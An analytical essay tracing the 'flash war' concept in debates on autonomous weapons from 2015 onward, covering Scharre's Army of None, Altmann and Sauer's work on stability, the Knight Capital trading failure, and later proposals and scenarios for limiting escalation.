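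*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) gave the argument its fullest academic treatment before Scharre's book. Altmann and Sauer began with the fear of friendly fire too fast for anyone to stop, which gives militaries a reason to keep people in control. They argued that similar concerns apply to relations between states, a subject they thought other scholars had neglected. The article, published in the international security journal *Survival*, drew mainly on the Cold War.

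They distinguished arms-race instability from crisis instability. In an arms race, each side builds more weapons in response to the other's. Crisis instability is the pressure to attack before anyone has had time to collect reliable information. Their main example was the missile with several warheads that can each hit a different target.

Such missiles were dangerous because they gave each government a reason to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece. By firing 20 missiles, either country could aim two warheads at every missile the other has. It would still have 80 missiles, while its enemy might have almost none. Each government therefore also has a reason to launch as soon as it receives a warning, perhaps 10 to 30 minutes before the warheads arrive. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would have to fire all its missiles to aim a single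 warhead at each target, and it would gain little.

Sauer had already applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons in 2016. Small, stealthy or very low-flying machines, or swarms of them, are hard to detect. If a government believed they could destroy its command centres or nuclear weapons, it might use those weapons while it still could. In this case people choose to attack because they fear losing the chance, and no machine has to react to another. A government could take this danger seriously even if it found a runaway exchange between machines far-fetched.

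The two kinds of instability reinforce each other. Robert Work, the American deputy defence secretary, said in March 2016 that the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Altmann and Sauer took this as evidence that a race for speed could weaken even a cautious government's restraint. Work's remark is good evidence of how one senior official saw the problem, but it was conditional and does not establish that the United States would abandon its restraint.

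Altmann and Sauer also strengthened the weakest step in Scharre's case, his assumption that the other side's machines would fire back. They noted that some advanced automatic systems already aimed at the source of incoming fire, which blurs the line between defence and offence. Gubrud's proposed ban on automatic return fire would have covered such systems. These systems are evidence that engineers can build machines that fire back, but not that two rivals would let such machines face each other without human approval.

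### Would armies use a weapon they cannot predict?

Jeangène Vilmer accepted that autonomous weapons might be unpredictable but doubted that this was a reason to ban them. He argued that states would not use weapons that proved too unpredictable, because they would serve no military purpose. France made the same point at the April meeting, saying that commanders want to know what is happening and to control it, and that a weapon with no link to a human operator would prevent both. Jeangène Vilmer also quoted Neha Jain, a law professor, who said that every soldier is "a wild card" and that armies accept the risk.

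This objection is strong against the idea that a government would knowingly buy an uncontrollable weapon, but much weaker against the fear of a flash war, in which each side's weapon may be entirely predictable on its own. Each of the two booksellers knew exactly what its own pricing program would do, but neither foresaw the price of $23.6 million. An army could likewise test its weapon for years, find it reliable and deploy it in good faith, yet not foresee how it would interact with an enemy's weapon. Soldiers are also not a close comparison, because thousands of them rarely make the same mistake within a second.

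Jeangène Vilmer also complained that delegates who warned of arms races or a lower threshold for war offered no precise scenario, which was true of much of what they said. At the same meeting, Scharre used the Soviet false alarm of 1983 to illustrate how automation might cause escalation. The incident shows the value of human judgement, but it involved no autonomous weapon and no interaction between machines. Scharre's report, published six weeks earlier, contained a better example, the drone that attacks a radar during a crisis. Borrie told the delegates that he worried most about "unknown unknowns", because they come from interactions that nobody can foresee. He may be right, but governments cannot easily write rules against dangers that nobody can specify.

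### Rules of the road or a ban

Scharre and the campaigners feared the same kind of accident but wanted different remedies. Scharre had proposed "rules of the road" in April 2015, and he wanted people in military networks as a safeguard. Gubrud and ICRAC wanted a treaty banning the weapons, and ICRAC had asked, also in April 2015, whether rules of the road would simply legalise them.

Rules would require less than a ban from the governments whose agreement matters most. Fourteen states supported a ban by the end of the April 2016 meeting, and Jeangène Vilmer judged that none of them could build autonomous weapons by itself in the foreseeable future. Russia had warned that it might leave the talks if they became too formal. A ban without the United States, Russia and China would not prevent a flash war between them, but a modest rule that they followed might. For example, they could agree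 that no weapon would return fire automatically near a disputed border in peacetime.

Governments might keep such a rule out of self-interest. Suppose that breaking it would give a state a military advantage worth *g* but raise the probability of an unwanted war by *p*, and that the war would cause a loss of *L*. The state does better to comply if *pL* is greater than *g*. A peacetime rule gives up little, so *g* is small, and even a slight risk of war makes compliance worthwhile. A complete ban also gives up speed in any future war, so *g* is larger and the state must believe in a larger *p* before it will agree. The threshold for *p* is one in a thousand if the loss would be a thousand times the advantage, and one in ten if it would be only ten times.

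By the same reasoning, the rule has two weaknesses. First, in a crisis each side fears that the other will strike first, so *g* rises just when the rule is most needed. Second, a runaway exchange needs fast machines on both sides. If a state secretly breaks the rule while its rival keeps it, the rival's weapons will not respond automatically, so the state runs less risk of a flash war. It may still cause an unwanted attack, and the rival's leaders may still choose to fight, but the fear of a flash war is not enough by itself to make both sides keep the rule, so they would need some way to check on each other.

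Rules written to protect civilians can also fail to prevent a flash war. Jeangène Vilmer wanted a non-binding code of conduct, modelled on an existing document about private military companies. States would use autonomous weapons only against clearly military objects, and only at sea, in the air, in space or in deserts. They would also use them only when people could not make the decision themselves, for instance because there was too little time or communications had failed. The code would protect civilians fairly well, but it would allow the weapons in several of the places that Scharre had called "quite troubling" for stability, and in conditions where nobody could stop an exchange of fire.

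Two other items in the code would help more. One is that people should always be able to cancel an attack. The other, which Jeangène Vilmer called programming doubt, is that a weapon should hold its fire and consult its commander when it encounters something unforeseen. If both sides' weapons did this, many loops would stop at the first unforeseen event. However, an enemy attack that a weapon correctly recognises is not unforeseen, so the rule would not stop it from responding.

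Gubrud supported a ban partly because he doubted human safeguards. He thought it was "asking a lot of humans" to stay calm when machines reported an attack, and by the time they had identified a false alarm, the weapons might already be fighting. UNIDIR had similar doubts, although it adopted some of Scharre's vocabulary. It warned that teaming people with machines would not by itself prevent accidents. Aerospace research had found that more automation can increase operators' workload while leaving them less aware of what the system is doing. A ban would avoid this problem by stopping machines from attacking on their own.

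He also argued that if governments could not agree on something as simple as a verified ban, they were even less likely to agree on complicated rules. This argument is less convincing because a ban, though simpler to state, requires governments to give up more, and they often accept narrow limits after refusing broad ones. Sauer himself thought the CCW might end with restrictions short of a ban, such as allowing the use of autonomous weapons only against equipment. That compromise would do almost nothing to prevent a flash war, which could easily start with an attack on an unmanned radar or a missile launcher.

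The campaigners' argument about timing was stronger. Sauer argued that while nobody has a weapon, a verifiable ban is the best outcome for everyone, because it prevents an arms race and nobody has to disarm. Once some states have the weapon, others will want it, and a preventive agreement may come too late. Altmann and Sauer expected autonomous weapons to spread quickly because they need no rare ores or centrifuges. Much of the hardware is on sale, and the rest is largely software, so even minor powers and armed groups might assemble crude versions. The drones in Ukraine suggest that Altmann and Sauer judged the spread of these weapons better than Jeangène Vilmer did. But a ban is also harder to enforce when the weapons are so easy to build.

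ICRAC's concern about legalising the weapons had some support outside the campaign. India, which had not joined the calls for a ban, warned in April 2015 that discussing only transparency would legitimise the production of the weapons. No treaty specifically prohibited them, so rules of the road would not have made a forbidden weapon legal, but they did carry a political risk. Sauer saw an emerging taboo against letting machines decide to kill, and a code for governments on the proper use of such machines could weaken it. Whether that loss would outweigh the benefit depends on how likely a ban was, and in 2017 it was not very likely.

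Both remedies depend on verification, which is difficult because the same drone can be under human control or fully autonomous. As Sauer admitted, the only difference may be a software switch. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that weapons could produce cryptographic proof that an accountable person had controlled them. Inspectors could ask for the proof after a suspicious attack. Such checks might deter a government from cheating, but they would come too late to stop an exchange of fire that lasted minutes.

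The two sides disagreed less in practice than their slogans suggested. Gubrud would have let automated defences shoot down incoming munitions under human supervision, and Sauer thought a ban could reasonably exempt systems that did only that. Scharre wanted a person to approve most attacks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosts a copy of the CNAS report on its website, although the report does not call for a ban. The choice makes sense because Scharre had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, so sceptical officials could not easily dismiss him as an activist. The Campaign also lists Altmann and Sauer's article among its resources and quotes their view that there are "legal, ethical and strategic reasons" for human control.

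Scharre spoke to the CCW's experts on 15 November 2017 about how fast the technology was changing. He did not mention flash wars, market crashes or interacting machines. A month earlier DeepMind had announced a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and then beat the company's 2016 version by 100 games to none. He said that if governments gave up such a fast-moving technology, they might lose uses of automation that could make war more humane, but he also opposed a "headlong rush" towards autonomy. He urged them to ask which decisions in war need human judgement, even if machines could do everything else. That question suited a forum already discussing human control, and governments could answer it without first choosing between a ban and rules of the road.

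## The 2018 book Army of None

The term "flash war" appeared in one sentence of Scharre's 2016 report, but he made it the title of one part of his book *Army of None*, which the trade publisher Norton published in April 2018. In the introduction, he asked general readers whether autonomous weapons could lead to a flash war, as automated trading had led to flash crashes. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun, of China's National University of Defense Technology, noted in their 2019 review *自主武器如何变革未来战争* ("How autonomous weapons will transform future war") that the book had climbed Amazon's list of military bestsellers and that Bill Gates had recommended it as one of his five books of the year.

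Two of the book's six parts deal with loss of control. Part III, "Runaway Gun", is about one side's weapon that fails and does not stop, the danger that takes up most of the 2016 report. Part IV, "Flash War", is about machines that react to one another. It has chapters on stock trading and military crises ("Bot vs. Bot"), on cyberspace, and on machines with human-level intelligence, though the last has little to do with flash wars. Scharre's fullest account of how autonomous weapons might start a war is in Part V, in the chapter "Playing with Fire".

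### A gun that keeps firing

When a machine gunner releases the trigger, a metal catch called the sear stops the gun from firing. If the sear is worn or missing, the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or someone breaks the belt that feeds it. Soldiers call this a runaway gun. Scharre was serving in Afghanistan when a soldier at his outpost caused one by trying to take apart a loaded light machine gun. It put a line of holes across a wall but killed nobody. In 2007 a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a firing range. Some news reports blamed a robot, but Scharre found that the cause was probably mechanical, and that the gun had swung towards the soldiers by bad luck.

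A runaway autonomous weapon would be more dangerous because it would aim at targets. As in 2016, Scharre judged the risk by how much harm the weapon could do before a person stepped in. The book adds interviews with people who operate such systems, including Captain Galluch of the Navy's training centre for Aegis, the system of radars, computers and missiles that defends American warships. Aegis can fire on its own in a mode called Auto-Special, but the crew watches it and can cut the power that launches the missiles. Scharre asked Galluch what he would think of a ship left in that mode with nobody on board, the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer at once.

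Galluch then described how the Navy might come to trust such a ship, through computer models, live firing and a rule of "build a little, test a little". He expected early disasters like the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner. His answer is good evidence that experienced operators regard the human supervisor as part of the system. No navy has run an unsupervised Aegis, so his answer doesn't show how often one would fail.

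### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The book's most detailed new case of a runaway machine is that of Knight Capital, a high-frequency trading firm that handled, by Scharre's figure, 17 percent of trading on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq. In late July 2012, Knight was preparing its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the exchanges, for a new trading scheme. According to the SEC, the router still contained a defective old function that nobody was meant to use, and Knight installed the new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the old function. The router then could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders.

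According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings*, Knight's router made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while processing 212 small customer orders. It made about 19,000 trades for each order, or nearly 1,500 a second. By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want in 80 of the stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74, by the SEC's count. Knight's net loss on these positions was more than $460 million.

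Scharre wrote that the developers had not installed a "kill switch", so engineers had to look for the fault while the program was still trading. He called Knight Capital bankrupt because it had only $365 million in assets. The Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) more accurately placed the firm at "the edge of bankruptcy", since new investors covered the losses and Knight survived long enough to be sold. Scharre also dated the failure a day early, to 31 July.

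A gun eventually runs out of ammunition, but Knight's router had no such limit. It was able to build up positions worth about eighteen times the firm's assets because traders do not have to pay for shares immediately. Only the length of time it ran limited the damage. If the loss had grown at a steady rate, Knight would have lost about $51 million in the first five minutes, and could have paid that from its own assets if it had stopped the router then.

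### A runaway gun and a forest fire

Scharre compared Knight's failure to a runaway gun and the crash of May 2010 to a forest fire. Knight bore most of its losses itself, while the 2010 crash spread through the whole market because other firms' programs reacted to the big seller and to each other. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the failure would have continued if everyone else had stopped reacting. Knight's router would still have sent its orders, since it was repeating its own mistake. The booksellers' price war would have ended at once if either program had held its price.

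A kill switch would have saved Knight most of its money, and a similar switch could stop a faulty weapon. It is less useful in a flash war, where each side's weapons may appear to be working properly and neither side wants to be the first to switch its weapons off.

Scharre distinguished runaway guns from interacting machines but did not keep to the distinction. He told the Knight story in Part IV, with the interacting machines, although it belongs with the runaway guns in Part III. Later in the same chapter, he moved from a warning about opposing networks to the Patriot fratricides, which involved no enemy machine. When he discussed how an accident might lead to war, he usually imagined one side's weapon killing people and the other side's leaders deciding to retaliate. That danger is serious, but it involves a runaway gun and then a human decision rather than interacting machines.

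Scharre's account of the crash had improved since 2015. Unlike the first articles on flash war, the book includes the European debt crisis, the volatile prices and the shortage of buyers, and Scharre acknowledges that the same program might have done no harm on another day. He also notes that Sarao reportedly switched off his program during the steepest part of the fall, which makes Sarao less likely to have been the main cause.

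The book adds that the booksellers' programs changed prices only once a day. Anyone at either company had weeks to stop the price war, but nobody did until the price had passed $23.6 million. This weakens the link between runaway loops and speed, since people can also lose control of a slow loop if they trust the machine enough to stop checking it.

### An arms race in speed

"Bot vs. Bot" begins with a competition among traders. When a share is briefly cheaper on one exchange than on another, the fastest firm takes the profit. Firms therefore keep their computers inside the exchanges' server rooms, and some pay extra to move them a few feet closer. Their programs trade in microseconds, and even a quick blink takes 100,000 microseconds, so no person can approve each trade. Every firm had a good reason to speed up, and together they created a market that people cannot follow. Scharre feared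 that armies would do the same.

The pressure on armies is probably weaker. A trading firm learns every day whether its rivals are faster, but an army may go decades without fighting an equal. Scharre found that militaries had been able to build weapons that search for their own targets for decades, but few had done so. He explained one reason in a May 2018 talk, published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None*. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that could fly beyond the horizon and look for Soviet ships by itself, but retired it in the 1990s. Ships carried only a few, and Navy people asked him why anyone would launch one without knowing where the enemy was. This objection doesn't apply to a drone, which comes back if it finds nothing. Militaries may therefore have held back more to avoid wasting weapons than out of caution.

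Scharre then looked for places where fast machines might meet in a crisis. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim, and Japan sent a fighter to intercept it. Japan later announced that it would shoot down drones that entered its territory, a harsher rule than it had for crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat shooting down a drone as an act of war and strike back. If each government had programmed its rule into a weapon, one drone flight could have automatically triggered both the shootdown and the Chinese retaliation.

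Militaries had also lost control of drones. In 2010 a US Navy drone strayed 23 miles towards the restricted airspace around Washington. In 2011 a stealth drone that American operators had lost over Afghanistan turned up in Iran, largely intact. In 2017 a US Army drone flew more than 600 miles before it crashed in Colorado. None of the three drones fired at anyone.

The cases in which someone fired are more reassuring. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey shot down drones over their own territory, and none of these incidents led to a wider conflict. Scharre thought this was partly because nobody disputed whose airspace it was, and he expected more trouble over places like the Senkakus. He may be right, though governments also find it easier to accept the loss of an uncrewed machine. In 2016, China seized an American underwater drone in the disputed South China Sea and returned it soon after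 Washington protested.

### How fast could a flash war be?

The 2016 report gave almost no reason to expect the other side's machines to fire back. In the book, Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University, explains how they might. She worried less about a single weapon than about networks. If Indian and Pakistani machines patrolled the border between the two countries, and each was allowed to escalate in self-defence and linked to other systems, one exchange of fire could bring in weapons that were nowhere near it. This mechanism is better than anything in the report, but it depends on governments giving their machines those permissions and links, and Roff did not give an example of a government that had.

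Scharre also interviewed Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Tousley liked the comparison with trading but was not worried about a flash war, because weapons take time to reach their targets. He said that even a hypersonic missile might need 20 minutes to fly 700 miles. At five times the speed of sound, the minimum for a hypersonic missile, the flight would take about twelve minutes, which is still far longer than a microsecond. Tousley made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare, where machines can do harm in milliseconds.

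Tousley's objection works best for forces that are far apart. If two armed patrols meet a mile from each other, a bullet crosses the gap in a few seconds. Even at longer range, travel time delays damage more than it delays decisions, because a missile battery can fire back as soon as its radar detects an enemy launch. Both sides might fire several times before anything hit its target, and many missiles cannot be recalled.

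At the end of the cyberspace chapter, in the part of the book called "Flash War", Scharre nevertheless accepted most of the objection. He wrote that a physical war that spiralled out of control in seconds "seems unlikely". Accidents with autonomous weapons would probably unfold over minutes or hours, giving people a chance to see what was happening and try to limit it.

Even minutes may not be enough time to intervene. Knight's engineers needed 45 minutes to stop their own program on their own computers, though they had every reason to hurry. Officers in a crisis would also have to work out what the enemy's machines were doing. Scharre warned that a failing weapon might not respond to an order to shut down, and that a government might not believe an enemy who said an attack was an accident. He wrote that the United States would hardly have stayed out of the war if Japan had blamed Pearl Harbor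 on a rogue admiral.

### The case of cyberspace

Scharre called a "flash cyberwar" a "real possibility". Like Velez-Green in 2015, he feared that automated systems would hack back into an intruder's network. Much of the technology already existed. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which seven computer systems, the finalists from more than a hundred teams, defended their own software and attacked each other's without human help. The winner, Mayhem, could find an unknown flaw, write a repair and decide when to install it.

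Mike Walker, who ran the contest, told Scharre that software that could write new code to achieve a goal was as hard to predict as time travel. AI systems now do this routinely, so attackers and defenders can automate far more than he expected.

Hacking back also had more political support than Velez-Green had thought. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, told Scharre that the Pentagon would let machines make some decisions in defence, including "a cyber counter attack". He admitted that such a counterattack might cause an airliner to crash although nobody had decided to shoot one down. Tousley, who worked two levels below him, wanted autonomy in cyberspace only for defence. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons exempted cyberweapons, although Scharre later thought cyberspace was the one area where a flash war was a real possibility. He had led the group that drafted the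 directive, and he explained that including cyberspace would probably have prevented agreement on any policy.

Scharre knew of no public example of automated hacking back, and the cyberattacks the book describes suggest that governments are slow to escalate. In 2007 attackers flooded Estonian websites with traffic 128 times in two weeks, disrupting banks and telephone networks. Iran later carried out 350 similar attacks on American banks. Neither campaign started a war, and people decided how to respond in both cases. This supports Scharre's wish to keep people in charge. It also means that a fast exchange between computers need not lead to a shooting war unless someone chooses one or has connected the computers to weapons.

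### "Playing with Fire"

The book's best argument for taking the danger of a "flash war" seriously is in the chapter on stability, which does not contain the phrase. Scharre compared a stable peace to a ball at the bottom of a bowl, which rolls back if someone nudges it, and an unstable one to a pencil balanced on its point. To judge the effect of autonomy, he followed advice from Michael Horowitz, his co-author of April 2015, that the fair comparison is between an autonomous weapon and one with the same range, speed and payload that waits for a person's approval. Otherwise a critic may blame autonomy for dangers that any drone or missile would bring.

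Autonomous weapons give mixed results on that test. An autonomous weapon can fight without a radio link, so an enemy has less reason to start a war by attacking communications satellites. But a weapon without a link cannot be called back if the two governments make peace. Scharre's example was the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which British and American troops fought because they had not yet heard that negotiators had signed a treaty.

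He thought the effect of speed was clearly bad. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, had written that the "premium on haste" was the greatest source of danger that peace would explode into war. Faster weapons raise that premium. But some automation could lower it, for example by finding targets sooner, which would give officers more time to decide whether to attack.

The book's strongest argument is that a machine could start a war without any fault, hack or unexpected interaction. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed that the United States would attack if Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When a U-2 was shot down, they changed their minds because it might have been an accident. Robert McNamara, then the defence secretary, later told the story. A machine programmed with their original decision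 would have attacked, perhaps starting a nuclear war.

David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave Scharre the psychological explanation. People predict their own wishes well in familiar situations but badly in new ones, an error called projection bias. Better software cannot correct this error, because the software would be doing what its owners had asked. The weakness of the argument is that leaders can choose what to delegate. Leaders who know they may change their minds can program their weapons to hold fire, and wrongly holding fire is much easier to correct than wrongly firing.

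Human control did not make the crisis safe either. Soviet forces shot down the U-2 although their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had ordered them not to fire on such planes. On the same day the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo at American ships, and only a superior officer who happened to be on board refused. An autonomous weapon would have obeyed Khrushchev's order about the spy planes. Scharre acknowledged this advantage but thought it would not make up for a machine's inability to recognize when an order no longer made sense.

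He also considered whether a government might want weapons it could not control, just as a driver in a game of chicken can force the other to swerve by throwing away the steering wheel. Horowitz imagined the American blockade of Cuba with robotic ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that crossed the line. The threat would work only if Soviet leaders believed it, and the Americans could not have proved it without showing them the code. Scharre then suggested what he called the "mad robot theory", that deploying a weapon may frighten an enemy into backing down if nobody knows what the weapon will do. This would be safe only if leaders overestimated the danger. Danks doubted that they could judge the danger, because people are poor at predicting systems in which each action provokes another.

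### Which limits would stop a loop?

In 2015 Scharre had asked for "rules of the road" without saying what they should be. The book sets out four possible agreements: a ban on fully autonomous weapons, a ban on those that target people, a code of conduct for robotic weapons, and a general principle that people must exercise judgement over the use of force. He thought a full ban was unlikely to survive a war, since a software change could turn a supervised drone into an autonomous one. A ban on weapons that target people seemed more realistic, because armies have less need of them, but he recognised that it would do nothing for stability.

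Scharre proposed the code of conduct in response to the danger of a flash war. Its main rule would be that "robotic vehicles should not fire unless fired upon", and any return fire would have to be limited and proportionate. The code would not be legally binding, and he expected it to collapse once a war began. He did not think this mattered, because the code was meant to stop a crisis from becoming a war.

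A rule against shooting first would prevent many accidents. A drone that obeyed it could not attack a radar merely for locking on to it. But if a weapon fired by mistake, the rule would let the other side's machines fire back, which is why Gubrud wanted to forbid automatic return fire. Proportionate replies would keep an exchange at the same level without ending it, and small errors would make it grow. If each side overestimated every attack by 10 percent, each full round would be 1.21 times as large as the one before, and after ten rounds the attacks would be nearly seven times as large. To end the exchange, a "limited" reply would have to be clearly smaller than the attack or restricted to a fixed number of shots.

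Scharre shows that a person can approve a drone's targets over a slow data link. The book prints a 12-kilobyte targeting picture from an American air strike in Iraq that is clear enough to show individual vehicles. A DARPA project planned to keep people in control over a link of 50 kilobits a second, about as fast as a 1990s telephone modem, which could send such a picture every two seconds. A person may therefore still be able to approve targets when an enemy jams most of a drone's signals. This weakens one of the main military reasons for full autonomy, though it does not help when the link fails completely or an attack arrives too fast for a person to respond.

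### Readers and reviewers

Scharre repeated the warning in September 2018 in *A Million Mistakes a Second*, an essay in Foreign Policy. It opens with Chinese military scholars' idea of a "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. It then moves from flash crashes to the claim that "a flash war would be downright disastrous". The passage covers drones and missiles as well as cyberweapons, but it omits the book's conclusion that a physical war was unlikely to run out of control in seconds. People who knew the idea only from such a summary would have thought Scharre more certain than he was.

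Reviewers mostly praised the book as a guide to the whole subject. Freedman (2018), in *Book Review* for Foreign Affairs, commended Scharre for going beyond the clichés about killer robots. Ricks (2018), in *Fighting Wars Past, Present and Future*, called it one of the most interesting military books he had read in some time, and disclosed that he had once been affiliated with CNAS. Zhu and Long found it useful but thought Scharre's standpoint and views had limits.

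In his review for Arms Control Today, also titled *Army of None*, Klare (2018) took the danger of escalation seriously but did not use the phrase "flash war" or mention the stock market. He was more concerned that drones might become able to find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which could lead a government to fire its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them. Altmann and Sauer had stressed the same risk in 2017. Klare agreed with Scharre that policymakers had neglected escalation, but evidently not because of the comparison with trading. The most direct challenge to the idea of a flash war came from Tousley, in the book itself.

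### A flash war without autonomous weapons

That November, three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), gave the term a different meaning. In *The Machine Beneath*, an essay in the National Defense University's journal *PRISM*, they imagined a "flash war" between the United States and China in which neither side had deployed fully autonomous weapons. They credited the term to a 2017 UNIDIR publication and did not mention Scharre. Their essay had won a prize in March, a month before his book came out, so they probably had the idea independently.

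In their story, both countries have software that collects intelligence from around the world and advises commanders. The American system is called EARS and the Chinese one AMAS. Neither can order an attack, but China lets AMAS start preparations by itself, such as moving supplies and repositioning satellites. On 17 May 2024 events go as follows, in local time:

- **4:35** A Vietnamese fishing boat collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons, and the ship sinks. An American carrier group enters the area ten minutes later.
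- **4:47** EARS reports that Chinese supply systems are starting up, satellites are moving and cyber intrusions have increased.
- **5:05** AMAS reports heavy traffic between American headquarters, where officials are discussing the EARS warning.
- **5:15** On advice from EARS, American leaders order a show of force to deter an attack.
- **5:20** AMAS interprets this as preparation for war and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree.
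- **5:20:07** EARS warns that missiles will land in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike.

By 6:24 the war is over and millions are dead. Each system has treated the other side's precautions as a threat, and its advice has led to new precautions that alarm the other side further. The booksellers' loop worked the same way, but here people approve every attack. They have only minutes to do so and cannot find out how the software reached its conclusions.

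The change of meaning overcomes Tousley's objection, because a missile's flight time does not matter if the leaders on both sides have already decided to fire. The safeguard that Velez-Green and Scharre relied on also fails, because a person approves every attack and the war happens anyway. But the term becomes less precise. Leaders have often misread each other's preparations and gone to war in a hurry, with no computers to advise them. If "flash war" covers any rapid war in which software gave bad advice, it no longer identifies what was new about the original fear, that machines would fight before anyone had decided to.

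Price and colleagues wrote the story as an illustration and chose each event so that it would end in war. The least convincing step is that American leaders accept a machine's advice to use nuclear weapons. Price and colleagues argued that people take greater risks under time pressure and already trust software they do not understand. Their best example was Man Group, an investment firm that at first isolated a trading system because engineers could not explain its trades. The firm began to use the system widely after tests showed steady profits, and by 2018 such software helped manage more than $12 billion.

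But an investment firm can check its software against thousands of trades, and a driver can check a map application on every journey. No government could test a system's advice on nuclear war that way, so leaders would have less reason to trust it. The story partly addresses this objection, because in it earlier versions of the system have predicted rivals' actions well for years, and Israel has used one to defeat a Syrian attack. After seeing such accurate forecasts, leaders might well trust the system's untested advice too.

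Price and colleagues did not want the United States to give up such software, because China and Russia would still pursue it. They proposed that the Pentagon extend its directive to software that advises commanders and end the exemption for many cyberweapons. They also suggested building delays into the systems and having them advise leaders to contact the other side before escalating. In their story, a telephone call at 5:05 might have stopped the escalation.

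Their boldest proposal was an international rule that software must not even recommend a strategic attack. This would be harder to enforce than a limit on weapons, because investigators can examine wreckage and radar records after an attack, but a recommendation on a screen leaves no evidence that a foreign government could inspect.

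## Objections and tests, 2018 to 2026

A machine's mistake could also help governments avoid a war. "If there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb," wrote Leys (2018), then a law student at Yale, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*. The paper describes a scenario in which a Russian air-defence battery near the Syrian border shoots down a Turkish jet with politicians on board. Russia says its targeting software may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check. Turkey demands American military action under the NATO treaty. The United States does not want to fight Russia, so it treats the attack as a possible accident and asks for inspections instead.

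Scharre had doubted that a government would believe an enemy who called an attack an accident. In Leys's story, the government doesn't have to believe it. It can accept an excuse it only half believes if it wants to avoid a war, or reject a true one if it wants to fight. Leys acknowledged that leaders might hold the weapon's owner responsible in either case. The excuse could also stop working, because a government that had seen it succeed might order a deliberate attack and blame the software.

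### More incidents, but less dangerous ones

In another of Leys's five scenarios, an American fighter and four uncrewed aircraft fly through airspace that China claims. A Chinese drone comes so close that one of the uncrewed aircraft rams it to protect the fighter. Both countries then send more drones. Leys thought the two countries would be less likely to escalate than if a pilot had died, because machines have no grieving families. For the same reason, governments might send machines where they would not have risked a crew. Autonomous weapons could therefore make such crises "more likely but less dangerous".

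Whether uncrewed patrols would make war less likely than crewed ones depends on how many incidents each causes and how likely those incidents are to escalate. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose crewed patrols cause two incidents a year, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to war. That is one war every fifty years on average. If uncrewed patrols caused ten incidents a year, they would make war less likely only if each incident had less than a 0.2 percent chance of leading to war.

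The scenario closest to a flash war begins when an American drone classifies the radar of an automated Chinese air-defence system as hostile and fires first. The drone and the air-defence system are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained their actions. The two governments accuse each other and go to war, and people do most of the fighting. Two weeks later the governments agree to a ceasefire, but an uncrewed American submersible that has lost contact with its commanders sinks a Chinese cruiser, and China walks out of the peace talks.

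Leys used trading algorithms to show why commanders might not foresee when their own weapon would fire first, and added a point about secrecy that Scharre had not made. Even if two armies learned how their weapons interacted, each would keep upgrading them, and the lessons might not apply to the new models. But some safeguards would still work after an upgrade, such as a rule against returning fire without approval, which works the same way however the weapon recognises its targets.

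Two years later, Leys proposed in the legal article *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* that autonomous weapons should sometimes have to absorb a first attack before they shoot back. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever use force before an enemy attacks. Leys adopted a common standard, which allows it only when the need for self-defense leaves "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A ship's crew may die if they wait too long, but a drone has no crew and a swarm can keep fighting after losing a few machines, so a government risks much less by making these weapons wait.

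Leys's rule would prevent a false alarm from triggering an attack. But like Scharre's code of conduct, it would still let a weapon respond to a real shot fired by mistake.

### Automation that buys time

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, who had used "flash war" in Defense One in April 2015, argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that the need to fight at machine speed and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much could increase the risk of unintended escalation. They also argued that well-designed automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give leaders more time to decide.

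For example, suppose that missiles take 25 minutes to arrive and that officers need 15 of those minutes to detect them, check the warning and pass it on, leaving the leader ten minutes to decide. If software cuts the officers' work to five minutes, the leader has twenty. The extra time helps only if the government uses it to think. A government could instead plan to launch ten minutes sooner, and the software would then make the crisis more dangerous.

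Scharre later suggested, in the 80,000 Hours interview, that AI could encourage caution if officers asked a system to make the best case that a warning is a false alarm. It might suggest that someone had loaded a training tape, or that the missile was a research rocket, and officers could then check. He was much more doubtful about software that estimates the probability of an attack. The Soviet Union built such a system, called VRYAN, in the 1980s. It collected signs of American preparations, such as growing stocks in blood banks, but KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had found anything, and they fed it bad information. VRYAN is a real precedent for the software whose advice leads two countries into war in Price and colleagues' story.

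The 2019 paper also distinguishes two kinds of unintended escalation. In accidental escalation, a state does something unintentionally, perhaps because a weapon malfunctioned. In inadvertent escalation, it acts deliberately without realising it has crossed the other side's red line. A flash war could involve both, if a faulty weapon fired and the other side's machines responded as instructed, without anyone knowing how the first side would interpret the response.

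Horowitz and his co-authors knew of no war that had started by accident. They wrote that accidents had often raised tensions between countries but had not led to escalation. This is only weak evidence against the risk of a flash war, because people had time to deal with those accidents.

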